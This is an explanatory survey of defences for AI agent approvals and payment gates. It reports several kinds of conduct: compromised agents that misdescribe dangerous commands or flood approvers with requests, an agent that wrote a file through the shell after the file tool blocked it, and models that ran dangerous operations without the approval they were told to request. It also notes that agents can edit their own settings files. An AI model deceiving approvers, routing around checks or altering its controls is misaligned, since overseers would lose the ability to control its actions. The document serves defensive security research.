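Bybit lacked a property that researchers on digital signatures call "what you see is what you sign", which means that the document on the screen matches the document the signature covers. Banks and makers of hardware wallets try to achieve this with a small trusted display that gets the transaction details from a secure chip instead of from a computer that an attacker may control.

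Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, applies the idea to coding agents and calls the result Consent Integrity. Many of these agents ask for permission before running a risky command, but the agent itself writes the summary that the user reads. In an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, a compromised agent describes a harmless step, or adds so much text that the dangerous part scrolls out of view. Weng's definition has four conditions:

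- A trusted program outside the agent renders the request from the real action and ignores the agent's description of it.
- The rendering includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go or whether the action destroys something permanently.
- The agent can't draw on the approval screen, cover it or answer it.
- Only the approved action can run.

No program can fully meet the second condition, because a short command may start another program that could do almost anything. Weng therefore requires only that the trusted program mark any action it can't interpret as uninspectable or high-risk, so that the user never sees a harmless-looking request for such an action.

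Weng's prototype decodes a command, reads any local script that the command would run, and looks for dangerous effects. In one example, the agent says it will "apply the recommended editor settings", but its command contains encoded text. The prototype decodes the text and warns that the command would download code from an outside server and run it.

Weng tested the prototype on two public collections of commands written by other people. GTFOBins lists ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, for example to read protected files. tldr-pages shows how people normally use such programs.

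| Collection | Commands | Passed without a prompt | Marked uninspectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTFOBins (known abuses) | 1,330 | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| tldr-pages (normal use) | 28,798 | 4.1% | 87.0% |

For the remaining commands, the prototype named a specific danger and asked the user.

Both weaknesses come from the prototype's list of trusted programs. Every abuse that passed without a prompt used a program on the list, and most normal commands counted as uninspectable only because their program wasn't on it. A longer list would reduce the number of prompts but let more abuses through. A larger share of abuses than of normal commands passed without a prompt because GTFOBins covers mainly well-known programs, which are more likely to be on the list, whereas tldr-pages includes thousands of obscure ones.

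Developers might see far fewer prompts in daily use than the table suggests, because the tldr-pages test counts every command once, while developers run a few common programs most of the time. The 10.0% includes minor cases. Of the 133 abuses that passed, 85 only wrote to temporary folders, while 21 exploited real gaps, such as text editors from which a user can open a command line. Weng assumed that the agent couldn't bypass the program or tamper with the approval screen, and didn't build protections against either, so the test measures only how well the prototype interprets commands.

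Trusted rendering is particularly hard for commands. A payment tool, by contrast, takes an amount, an account number and perhaps a reference, and a program can display all of them. Trusted rendering is therefore much more practical for the supplier payment than for a coding agent.

### What a trusted approval card contains

An approval card can mislead even if every value on it is correct. Kodathala and colleagues sent an MCP client an approval request padded with 400 blank characters, and the protocol's software passed it on unchanged. Such padding can push the important part of a request off a small screen.

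The approval gateway ASU builds its card from the stored action and follows several rules to make it harder for an agent to mislead the approver. The title lists every recipient or account, so the agent can't hide one among the minor fields. ASU replaces runs of blank characters with a visible marker and a count. It puts the agent's own explanation in a closed box labelled untrusted. Field names chosen by the agent appear in a separate part of the card, so that the approver doesn't mistake a field called "Verified by client" for a statement by the gateway.

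In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to email a report to the user's boss. The compromised agent adds a blind copy to the attacker's address and describes the email truthfully except for the copy. The researchers showed this request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the card.

### Language models as approvers

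The email was one of 23 attacks in a larger test, which also included 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. Kodathala and colleagues collected 6,120 decisions from the 15 models, which came from nine developers. Each model received the user's task with either the agent's description or the trusted card.

| What the model read | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
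| The trusted card | 98% | 16% |

Every model caught more attacks from the card (90% to 100%) than from the description (13% to 52%). The models never caught a hidden recipient from the description, because it contained nothing suspicious. They caught 96% of lookalike web addresses from it, because the agent repeated the address there. Their lowest catch rate from the card was 88%, for plausible substitutions, where the agent had swapped one believable value for another.

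Most of the false refusals were a side effect of the test, which used placeholder text where a real message or report would go. The card displayed this text, and in 88 of the 103 false refusals the model's stated reason was the placeholder. Without those cases, the false refusal rate would be about 2%. The placeholders can't explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92% if every refusal that mentioned one counted as a miss.

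These results are good evidence that a model should read the action itself and not the agent's account of it. They don't show that a model would catch a compromised registry. In the test, the models could detect an extra recipient or a changed value by comparing the card with the user's task. A false account number from the registry wouldn't conflict with a request to pay the supplier, so the approver would still need a second source for the number.

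### Simulated people and the second device

Kodathala and colleagues tested no human participants. Their other experiments used programs that imitate a person's mistakes at rates the researchers chose, so the results depend on those rates.

In one experiment, the agent requested a malicious action but described the action the user wanted. The attack succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the approval card and 3% of the time with ASU's card. However, the simulated approver compared the whole card with the task and never overlooked anything, which no person can do. Another simulated approver, which believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, did no better with ASU's card than with the agent's. Removing the explanation from the card cut that approver's failures from 54% to 5%, but made almost no difference for the language models. Nobody has tested how removing it affects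 people, so leaving the explanation out seems safer.

The researchers also tested whether the approver needs a second device by showing the same trusted card on the agent's own computer instead of a phone. The phone made no measurable improvement. Results matched in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated approver, and the other three differed because ASU offered standing permissions, which the version without a phone didn't.

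However, no attack in these experiments tampered with the computer's display, so the phone could not have helped. The Bybit attackers did tamper with the display. A separate device is useful against such an attack if it interprets the transaction itself and shows the result in readable form. The phone also produces a signature that an outsider can check later, a benefit these experiments didn't measure.

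### How often people catch unsafe requests

Studies with human approvers are less encouraging than the tests with language models. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so the approver has to know how the agent made the file to spot the violation.

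Each volunteer used one of four approval screens and judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

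Users who saw more information approved fewer unsafe actions, but even with the best screen they approved almost a quarter of them. The gap between the last two screens could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each one. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, users approved seven unsafe actions out of 30 with each of these two screens.

These rates may not carry over to a finance department. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and trained staff might do better. But half of the requests were unsafe, which probably kept the participants alert. A clerk who sees one fraudulent payment among thousands of genuine ones has much less reason to look closely.

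Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied agents that do more than the user asked. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the agent's task, such as buying travel insurance or reading the user's bank transactions. The 34 participants whose approval was needed for every action let through 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task. Some participants may have wanted the extra help, so this isn't simply a rate of missed attacks.

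Yan's figures also give a rough estimate of what a second approver adds. On average, participants approved 40.3% of the unrequested actions. If two people decided independently, both would approve about 20%, so adding the second person would halve the number of approvals. This estimate calculates the chance separately for each action and takes the average. Squaring 40.3% gives about 16%, which is too low because approval rates varied between actions. Of the 34 participants, 88% approved a call to the airport, while only 21% approved a public post that the user was travelling. The benefit would probably be smaller if the second person could see that a colleague had already approved.

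### Fatigue and flooding

People may also become less careful with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, made by 400 software developers on public projects. Between the first tenth of the developers' reviews and the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

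The agents may have improved during the study, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but Yu and colleagues couldn't measure this. They consider habit the more likely explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments the most. Reviewing code takes longer than answering a permission prompt, so the study is only indirect evidence about prompts.

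Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had the same habit of clicking through familiar prompts, and that they sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. Other users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that a weakness in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. The paper covers only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often prompts prevent damage.

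An attacker can cause fatigue by flooding the approver with requests until one is approved. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulation, flooding always succeeded when the gateway had no limits. ASU allows one open request per session, merges repeated requests and locks the agent out after three refusals. With these limits, flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, depending on how careless the simulated approver was assumed to be. Any limit still leaves the attacker a few attempts. Requiring two people to approve the same request should make flooding harder, because both would have to wrongly approve it.

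Asking the approver fewer questions may help if the important ones remain. In another simulation, each prompt made the approver more likely to accept the next. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway asked about everything and in 62% when it asked about nothing. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, they succeeded in 31%, mostly through actions that no longer needed approval. The difference between 35% and 31% is too small to rely on, since it changes with the assumed rate of fatigue. The simulation still gives some support to checking account numbers only when they are new or have changed.

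### Automatic approval

Developers of coding agents have responded to fatigue by letting a model approve routine actions. Anthropic made this the default in Claude Code in 2026, according to an announcement cited by Kodathala and colleagues. An independent stress test cited by Weng found that the feature missed a substantial share of risky actions, especially when the user hadn't made clear what the agent was allowed to do. The test dates from the first half of 2026, so the current version may perform better. Unclear instructions are a problem for any approver, though, because it can't check an action against a limit that nobody stated.

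Detecting a doubtful action is only useful if somebody stops it. In a second version of Yan's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed the 18 actions first. It allowed eight and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. The 44 participants in this group approved those seven actions 46.1% of the time.

Rules that users set in advance had the same weakness. Yan let a third group of users choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions.

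A program that can refuse an action doesn't have this problem. Hossain and colleagues built one that tracks which data went into each file and compares every consequential action with the user's instructions. In tests on an agent using Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, the program cut the share of malicious runs with an unauthorised action from 43.3% to 5.0%. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, compared with 104 without the program. In these tests the program blocked any action for which it lacked evidence, but Hossain and colleagues suggest referring those cases to a person, with a note of what is missing.

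## Where the check is enforced, and what happens if the checker fails

A program that can refuse an action protects a company only if the agent has no other way to carry it out. Suppose the gate refuses to send €18,000 to the attacker's account because only the registry has endorsed the account number. If the agent can run commands and its computer stores a password for the company's online banking, the agent could still log in and make the transfer.

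### The gate as a reference monitor

A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. James Anderson set out three criteria for such monitors in 1972, and *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies them to agents. The monitor must check every relevant access. The programs it governs must be unable to change it. It must be small and simple enough for someone to show that it is correct.

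For the supplier payment, the gate therefore has to sit between the agent and the payment service, and run where the agent can't edit its code or settings. It should also decide by fixed rules. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write such rules in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. One of their examples is

`Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).`

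A rule blocks any protected call that has no approval. A company could define approval (`HasApproval`) so that a payment needs two signed endorsements of the account number. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, the action is denied. The same facts always produce the same decision, which isn't true of a language model.

Many developers would have to add such a gate themselves. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) found no built-in authorisation check in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, three widely used toolkits for building agents. Their own test version of a check took about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision, which suggests that speed is no obstacle. Both researchers work for a company that sells such checks.

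### Why an instruction to the model is no substitute

A company could instead write the rule into the model's instructions and leave the payment tool as it is. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes the weakness of this arrangement. It examines tools that execute any correctly formatted call, even one the written policy forbids. When the model overlooks the policy, the action succeeds and no error appears.

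A written instruction also fails all three of Anderson's criteria, as Li and colleagues point out. The model may not follow it, an attacker's text in the same input can contradict it, and nobody can predict how the model will respond to every input.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a prompt that told models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each received this prompt and judged 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations (349 of 447 readable decisions).

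The 78.1% figure overstates how often the models disobeyed, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone would approve its own request. A model that asked for confirmation was following the prompt. But some models clearly disobeyed. GPT-6 Astra chose to execute in 67.3% of its calls and asked for confirmation in the rest. Only a fifth of the cases were harmless, so even if it executed all of those, it also executed at least 59% of the others without asking.

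DeepSeek asked for confirmation in 62.7% of its calls on harmless cases. The models were also inconsistent. When Jing ran cases five times each with the setting that should make answers most predictable, a model made the same decision every time in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

A gate can block a protected action even when the model wrongly requests it. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 48 tasks in which the agent received an invalid proof of approval. Nemotron 3 Super requested the protected action in 52.1% of these trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%, while GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. The gate executed none of the requests.

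The zero follows from the gate's design, since it rejects every invalid proof. The request rates show how often the gate is needed. A company that counted only executed actions would wrongly conclude that all four models were equally safe, and would miss differences that would matter if it connected a tool without the gate.

The models also had less information than the gate, because they read a description of the proof while the gate checked the signatures. In a separate test of ten kinds of defect, only an outdated approval, which a model can recognise from its date, made a large difference on at least three models. It reduced their requests by 33 to 73 percentage points.

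Using a second model as the gate brings back some of the same problems. Li and colleagues examined the models that approve actions in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Both blocked the action when their connection failed or returned nonsense, which is the safe response. But both read text the agent had written, and Codex CLI stored the verdict in a file the agent could change. The researchers didn't try to trick either model into approving something harmful, so they have shown an opening for an attack but not how often one would succeed.

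### Closing the other routes

A check outside the model can still be bypassed if it covers only one of the agent's tools. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, write a file outside its permitted folder. In four of five runs, the model first tried the file tool, which blocked the write. In all five, it wrote the file through the shell tool, which runs any command and didn't have the file tool's check.

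The designers of a payment system can avoid this by making the payment service reject requests from everyone except the gate. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) takes this approach with cloud systems. The agent holds no credentials that can change anything, and the systems accept changes only with the credentials of the broker, which acts as the gate. In the supplier example, the agent's computer would hold no online banking password, and the bank would accept only payment orders signed by the gate, so it would reject any order the agent sent directly.

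*Faramesh* (2026) reports a test of a similar design, in which the program that executes actions requires a signed decision from the gate. None of 10,000 direct calls without a signed decision succeeded.

### Jing's four roles

Jing built a system for agents that work with files and commands on a Windows computer. It divides the work among four roles:

- The planner drafts an action.
- The gate allows it, refuses it or asks for a person's approval.
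- The executor runs the action, after checking again that the gate approved exactly this one.
- The auditor reads the log at regular intervals and reports anything unresolved.

The gate, its policy and the log are all in places that the agent can't write to.

Jing tested the system on 313 cases, including 117 workable attacks that disguise a dangerous command, for example by writing a file's location in an unusual form. The table shows how many of these attacks succeeded as Jing added protections.

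| Configuration | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full system with all four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full system plus operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox in the last row is an operating-system limit on which files the agent's programs can change. It accounts for the whole fall from 30.8% to 7.7%. A gate that reads commands has to recognise every way of expressing a forbidden action, whereas the sandbox blocks the change when a program attempts it, however the attacker phrased the command.

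The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran some of the attacks against the real one, 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect, but they weren't the ones the simulation had predicted, so the close match is a coincidence. Better evidence comes from 88 commands that Jing tried with and without the real sandbox. Removing it let 45 more of them run. The tests also showed that the sandbox stopped the agent from writing outside its folder on any drive, but not from deleting a file on a different drive.

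The 11.1% is six harmless tasks out of 54. The gate approved all six and the sandbox blocked them, partly because the two had different lists of permitted folders. Matching the lists would remove some of these refusals.

These percentages wouldn't apply to the supplier payment. A payment order has a few fixed fields, so there are far fewer ways to disguise it, and a limit on local files wouldn't stop the payment. The bank, rather than a sandbox, would enforce the check by refusing orders without the gate's signature. Jing's figures for the gate also count requests for approval as granted, so a company whose approvals come from somebody other than the agent should do better.

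Jing found four defects in the software, all by running tests and none by reviewing the design:

- A programming error made two kinds of request fail every time. The gate treated the error as a refusal, so the system merely looked stricter than it was.
- The gate checked the description of an approved script but not the script itself, so an attacker could replace the file after approval. In two of seven variants of this attack, the new script deleted a decoy file.
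- An attacker could use some approvals twice. The second use looked like any other approved action.
- When several programs wrote to the log at once, some records disappeared. The loss was 9.66% with two programs and 31.32% with eight.

Jing repaired all four defects. A company that installs a gate should test it the same way, because reviewing this gate's design revealed none of them.

### A pipeline with a compromised validator

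In Jing's tests, the agent was the attacker and the gate was uncompromised. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) instead placed the attacker in the agent that approves actions, in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*.

Their pipeline has a supervisor that assigns tasks, a researcher that gathers information, a validator that reviews the proposed action, and an executor that carries it out on an email database. In the test, they replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything without consulting a model. They used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and repeated the test three times. Without further protection, every unsafe action went through.

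The researchers then gave the executor two checks. The first required a token that was signed with a secret and could be used only once, for one task. The second compared the action with a separate policy that listed what the system was allowed to do. The validator still skipped its review every time, but the executor carried out no unsafe actions.

The attacker in these tests held the signing secret, so it could produce valid tokens. To find out which check had stopped the attack, Safin and colleagues tried each alone, in a single run of the 60 tasks. The token check alone gave the same results as no protection, while the policy check alone gave the same results as both checks together. A token should stop an attacker who doesn't have the secret, but they haven't tested that yet.

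The policy scored perfectly partly because its main version copied the correct answers for the test tasks. A second version, a hand-written list of permitted actions and data, also stopped every attack. Members of the same team wrote both the list and the tasks, so this result shows that the executor enforces its policy but is weaker evidence of how easily a company could write a good one.

A list like this wouldn't stop the false account number, because paying a supplier is a permitted action. If the policy checked only the type of action, the €18,000 would go to the attacker. The gate needs to check the endorsements of the account number. It should require endorsements signed by the registry and the bank, and not accept another component's token as proof that both exist. Otherwise, anyone who controls that component or its secret can falsely claim both endorsements.

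Safin and colleagues also used one shared secret to create and check tokens, so every component that could check a token could forge one, a problem that public-key signatures avoid.

### If an attacker controls the gate

An attacker who controls the program that counts endorsers can skip the count and send the bank a signed order. The attacker then needs only one compromise, whatever the threshold. Zhu and colleagues accordingly state that their authority cut no longer applies once the verifier is compromised.

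Moving the gate away from the agent is a first step. *aiAuthZ* (2026) puts the policy, the keys and the gate on a separate computer that the agent has no credentials for. This protects the gate against a compromised agent, but not against an attacker who has stolen an administrator's password.

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) presents a design in which a program can ask a hardware keystore to sign something but never receives the signing key. An attacker who took over the gate could still request signatures, but only until the company regained control. With a copy of the key, the attacker could keep signing until the bank stopped accepting it.

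Threshold signatures go further by removing the single key. The idea rests on secret sharing, which Adi Shamir described in 1979. For a threshold of two, choose a random number a and let

f(x) = s + ax

where s is the secret key and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number. Three machines receive the shares f(1), f(2) and f(3). Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key. For instance, s = 2f(1) − f(2). One share alone reveals nothing, because for every possible key there is a line that passes through it.

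In a threshold signature, each machine uses its share of the key to compute part of a signature, and two parts combine into a complete signature that the bank can check in the usual way. The machines never put the key back together. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes agents that hold one share while independent devices or services hold the others, so that stealing the agent's share isn't enough to sign.

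Splitting the signing key across three machines protects against a compromised gate only if each machine collects and checks the endorsements itself before signing. If the machines rely on the gate's check and sign whatever it sends, an attacker who controls the gate gets all three signatures. In that case, splitting the key only makes it harder to steal.

The three gates also have to be independent, just as endorsers do. If all three ran the version of Jing's program that accepted used approvals, an attacker could replay an approval at each of them.

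As with endorsers, no single gate should be able to block every payment. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) reports a simulation with five validators in which a single validator could halt all the work by always refusing.

### Who may change the rules

An attacker who can edit the gate's policy can defeat the check without breaking the gate's code or stealing its key. The attacker could lower the threshold from two to one, register their own key under the bank's name, or add a tool to the list of trusted ones. Palumbo and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantee, which doesn't hold if the policy permits actions that can alter the policy or the monitor.

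The first requirement is that the agent can't change these settings, and popular agents don't always meet it. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI could all write to their own settings files when Li and colleagues ran them with permission checks bypassed. The researchers didn't show that the changes took effect.

People who can change the settings are a harder problem, because somebody has to have that authority. One approach is to divide it. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, 2026), the data's owner sets an upper limit on what any agent may do, and the policy for a particular agent can only tighten that limit. If the finance department set a minimum of two endorsers, the team running the payment agent could raise it to three but not lower it to one. *APPA* similarly limits approvers by declaring in advance which exceptions each may grant.

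The owner's account is still a single point of failure. The company can apply the two-principal rule here too, by requiring two administrators to sign any change to the policy, the list of trusted tools or the list of endorsers' keys. Neither administrator should also run the registry, because an attacker who stole that person's account could both falsify the number and help to weaken the check on it. If there are several gates, each should verify both signatures before it loads a new policy.

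The gates must also apply the same version of the policy, or an attacker could use a decision made under an older, weaker one. In *Faramesh*, each decision records the policy version it was made under, and the executor rejected all 50,000 attempts to use an outdated version.

### What a log prevents and what it reveals

A tamper-evident log is a record in which later changes leave traces. The simplest form is a hash chain. Each entry eᵢ gets a digest that also covers the previous digest:

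hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Editing an old log entry changes its digest and all later ones. An attacker who controls the whole log can recompute the digests, so someone outside the attacker's control must hold a recent one for comparison. The log's operator could also show one version to the company and another to its auditor. *NovaFabric* (2026) addresses this by having several independent witnesses sign each new digest before anyone accepts it.

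None of this stops a payment, because the log reveals an edit only afterwards, when the €18,000 may already be gone. A log helps prevent an attack only if the gate has to check it before acting. For example, the gate refuses a replayed approval because it finds the earlier use in the record of used approvals. This is also why the records lost from Jing's log were a security problem as well as an accounting one.

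A log can also be false even if nobody has altered it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made aider's software write false records. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a made-up sentence. The chain passed verification all 28 times, because nobody had changed the records after the software wrote them.

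*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that stronger seals can't fix this. Suppose the gate's log lists 40 payments, each with two endorsements. Those may be all the payments, or a compromised gate may have made a 41st without endorsements and not recorded it. The log is identical in both cases, so nobody can conclude from the log alone that every payment had two endorsements. Numbering the entries reveals a deleted entry, but not a payment that was never recorded.

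The remedy is for someone else to keep a second record. Dai and colleagues kept one outside the agent's software and compared it with the software's own record. On one set of runs, the comparison detected 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones. None of the sixteen agent-building toolkits they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the toolkit.

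For payments, the bank's statement can serve as the second record. The company can match each payment on it against the endorsers' own copies of their signed endorsements. If those copies are complete, a payment without two endorsements means that somebody got around the rule. If the company does this every night, an attacker who controls the gate has at most a day before the first theft shows up. If the bank also holds payments to new accounts until the comparison is finished, the company can cancel a fraudulent payment before the money leaves.

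The comparison finds nothing wrong if the attacker controls both the registry and the bank's confirmation service, because both endorsements are genuine, the log is complete and the statement matches it. The company learns of the theft when the supplier asks why nobody has paid the invoice. The log shows which two services endorsed the false number, so the company knows where to start investigating.

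## Requiring two parties to release or change a tool

A gate applies the two-principal rule when the agent is about to act, and by then an attacker may already control one of the endorsers. A software publisher can apply the rule earlier, so that no single person or stolen password can release a new version of a tool. The company that runs the agent can also apply it whenever it adds a tool to the trusted list or accepts an update.

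Suppose the payment agent reaches the supplier registry through an MCP server called the connector. A small software firm publishes the connector on npm, and three of its developers, Ana, Ben and Carla, can release new versions. A single malicious version could give every customer's agent false account numbers.

### Two people review each change

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software from tampering. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released in November 2025, added rules for writing and reviewing source code. At the highest level, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch, which is typically the copy of the code that a project builds its releases from. SLSA's *Source* allows the author to be one of the two. For the connector, a review would go like this:

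1. Ana uploads a change from an account that the code-hosting system has authenticated.
2. The system shows Ben exactly what would differ if he accepted it.
3. Ben approves that revision. If Ana then edits the change, his approval lapses.
4. The system adds the change only to the branch Ben reviewed it for. Moving it to another project requires a new review.

Ben's approval therefore covers one revision in one place, much as an action-bound approval covers one payment. Ana could try to hide malicious code by adding it in one revision and removing it in the next, so that the combined change looks clean to Ben. The malicious revision would remain in the project's history, where somebody could build from it. SLSA therefore requires every revision that enters the branch to go through the full process.

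SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so two coding agents can't satisfy the rule by approving each other's work. But a project may permanently exempt a trusted robot, such as a program that updates the libraries the project uses. The exemption is safe only if no single person can influence the robot's code. An administrator could also switch off the review requirement, add a change and switch it back on, so SLSA recommends two-person approval for administrators too.

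### Building from the reviewed code

Code review doesn't help if Ben can build a different package on his laptop and upload it. A build attestation closes this gap by recording which code went into the package. The build platform, the service that turns source code into a package, signs the attestation. SLSA's attestations use the format of in-toto, a framework that also lets a project specify who must carry out each step of a release.

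The build platform fetches the connector's code from the official repository and builds the package. It then signs a statement containing the package's digest, the repository, the revision and the build instructions. The build can't access the signing key, so malicious code in the connector can't forge a statement. Before installing the package, the customer's software checks the signature, compares the digest with the file it downloaded, and checks that the statement names the expected repository.

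SLSA gives the example of Codecov, where an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file directly to the place where users downloaded it. An attestation would have shown that the file didn't come from the expected build, if users had checked it. The SolarWinds attackers compromised the build platform and inserted their code during each build. SLSA's higher build levels make this harder, but customers still have to trust the platform.

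### Requiring several release keys

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for software updates in which several people can hold release keys. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* defines a signature threshold as the minimum number of a role's keys that must sign. There are four required roles:

- The root role lists the keys and thresholds for all the roles.
- The targets role lists the digests of the files that customers may install.
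- The snapshot role lists the current versions of the targets lists, so an attacker can't combine old and new ones.
- The timestamp role regularly confirms which snapshot is the latest.

With a two-of-three threshold for the targets role, Ana would check the new connector and sign a list containing its digest. Ben or Carla would check and sign the same list. The customer's update program, which came with the root keys, would count the signatures and then compare the listed digest with the downloaded file's digest. It must count each key only once, or Ana could approve a release alone by signing twice.

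According to The Update Framework, an attacker with fewer keys than the threshold can't make customers install a malicious file. The timestamp key must stay online because a program uses it automatically, but an attacker who steals only that key can at worst keep customers on an old version. Theft of the root keys is far more dangerous, because whoever controls enough of them can replace the release keys. The specification recommends keeping the root keys offline and warns that safe recovery is nearly impossible once an attacker has enough of them.

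A high threshold for releases is therefore only as strong as the threshold for the root. Foundries.io's documentation page *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold* describes a product that requires two signatures for production releases by default, but only one for the root. With those settings, an attacker who stole one root key could authorize new release keys without stealing the two existing ones.

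### What npm enforces in 2026

npm, which belongs to GitHub, doesn't require two people to approve a release. It does offer staged publishing, a feature that GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced in May. A developer or an automated workflow submits a new version to a waiting area. A maintainer, meaning someone with the right to publish the package, then approves it with two-factor authentication, as npm's *Staged publishing* explains. The approval button stays disabled until npm has scanned the version for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

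Staging protects best against a compromised workflow. A project can give its workflow a credential that can submit versions but not release them. However, the same maintainer can submit and approve a version. A maintainer can also approve up to 100 packages with a single two-factor check, which saves large projects a lot of work but means one careless approval can release all of them.

Old permissions can undermine staging as well. A package may have several publishing configurations, and npm accepts a release if any one of them allows it. A forgotten configuration that permits direct publishing would let an attacker skip staging. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) notes that a token limited to staging can still move the labels that determine which version installers fetch. Someone who stole such a token could use it to send users back to an old version with a known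 flaw. Tokens that publish directly without a second factor still work, although npm aims to end this in January 2027.

### One stolen credential

Suppose Ben gets an email that appears to come from npm, and types his password and one-time code into a fake login page. The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) describes how the maintainer of chalk, a widely used npm package, fell for such an email. Ben's login used two factors, but he supplied both, so it still relied on only one principal.

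The table compares three ways of releasing the connector, assuming that the attacker has no root keys. It also assumes that the build system's token can publish without a second factor under direct publishing, but that under staging it can only submit versions.

| What the attacker controls | Direct publishing | Staged publishing | Two of three release keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The build system's token | Malicious version released | Version waits for a maintainer | Rejected, no signatures |
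| Ben's account and second factor | Malicious version released | Attacker approves the version | Rejected, no signatures |
| Ben's account, second factor and release key | Malicious version released | Attacker approves the version | Rejected, one signature |
| The same for both Ben and Carla | Malicious version released | Attacker approves the version | Malicious version released |

With two of three keys, Ana and Carla can also keep releasing updates while they replace Ben's key.

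The three keys have to be independent, as endorsers do. If Ana and Carla sign whatever the build system gives them, an attacker who compromises the build system gets two genuine signatures. If the build produces identical files each time, Ana and Carla could instead each build the package from the reviewed code on their own computers and compare the digests.

npm checks approvals on its own servers, so an attacker who broke into npm could bypass staging. A TUF check runs on the customer's computer and would still reject the package. npm has no two-of-three rule, so the firm would have to provide the signatures and its customers would have to install a program that checks them.

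### What the MCP Registry checks

The official MCP Registry is a public list of MCP servers, still in preview according to its documentation. It checks who owns a name. According to the project's description on pkg.go.dev, a publisher can register a server by logging in to GitHub or by proving control of a web domain. For an npm package, the registry also checks that a name inside the package matches the listing, according to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*. The registry leaves code scanning to npm and other services, and a single GitHub account is enough to publish.

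INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that emerged in May 2026 in one of these ownership checks. The MCP Registry had to fetch a container image (a packaged program) to check who owned it. If the image's host refused because of too many requests, the registry accepted the listing without checking. Publishers could therefore list images they didn't control under their own names. Version 1.7.9 fixed the flaw.

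Proof of ownership can prevent one publisher from changing another's tool, but it doesn't make either publisher trustworthy. *WebMCP-Phalanx* tested an ownership check for WebMCP, a draft standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents. A page may load advertising scripts that run under the same web origin (roughly, the site's address) as its own code. Without protection, a malicious script could replace or remove the page's tools in all 20 trials. WebMCP-Phalanx gives each script a credential for the tools it registers and requires that credential for any change. With this protection, none of these attacks succeeded.

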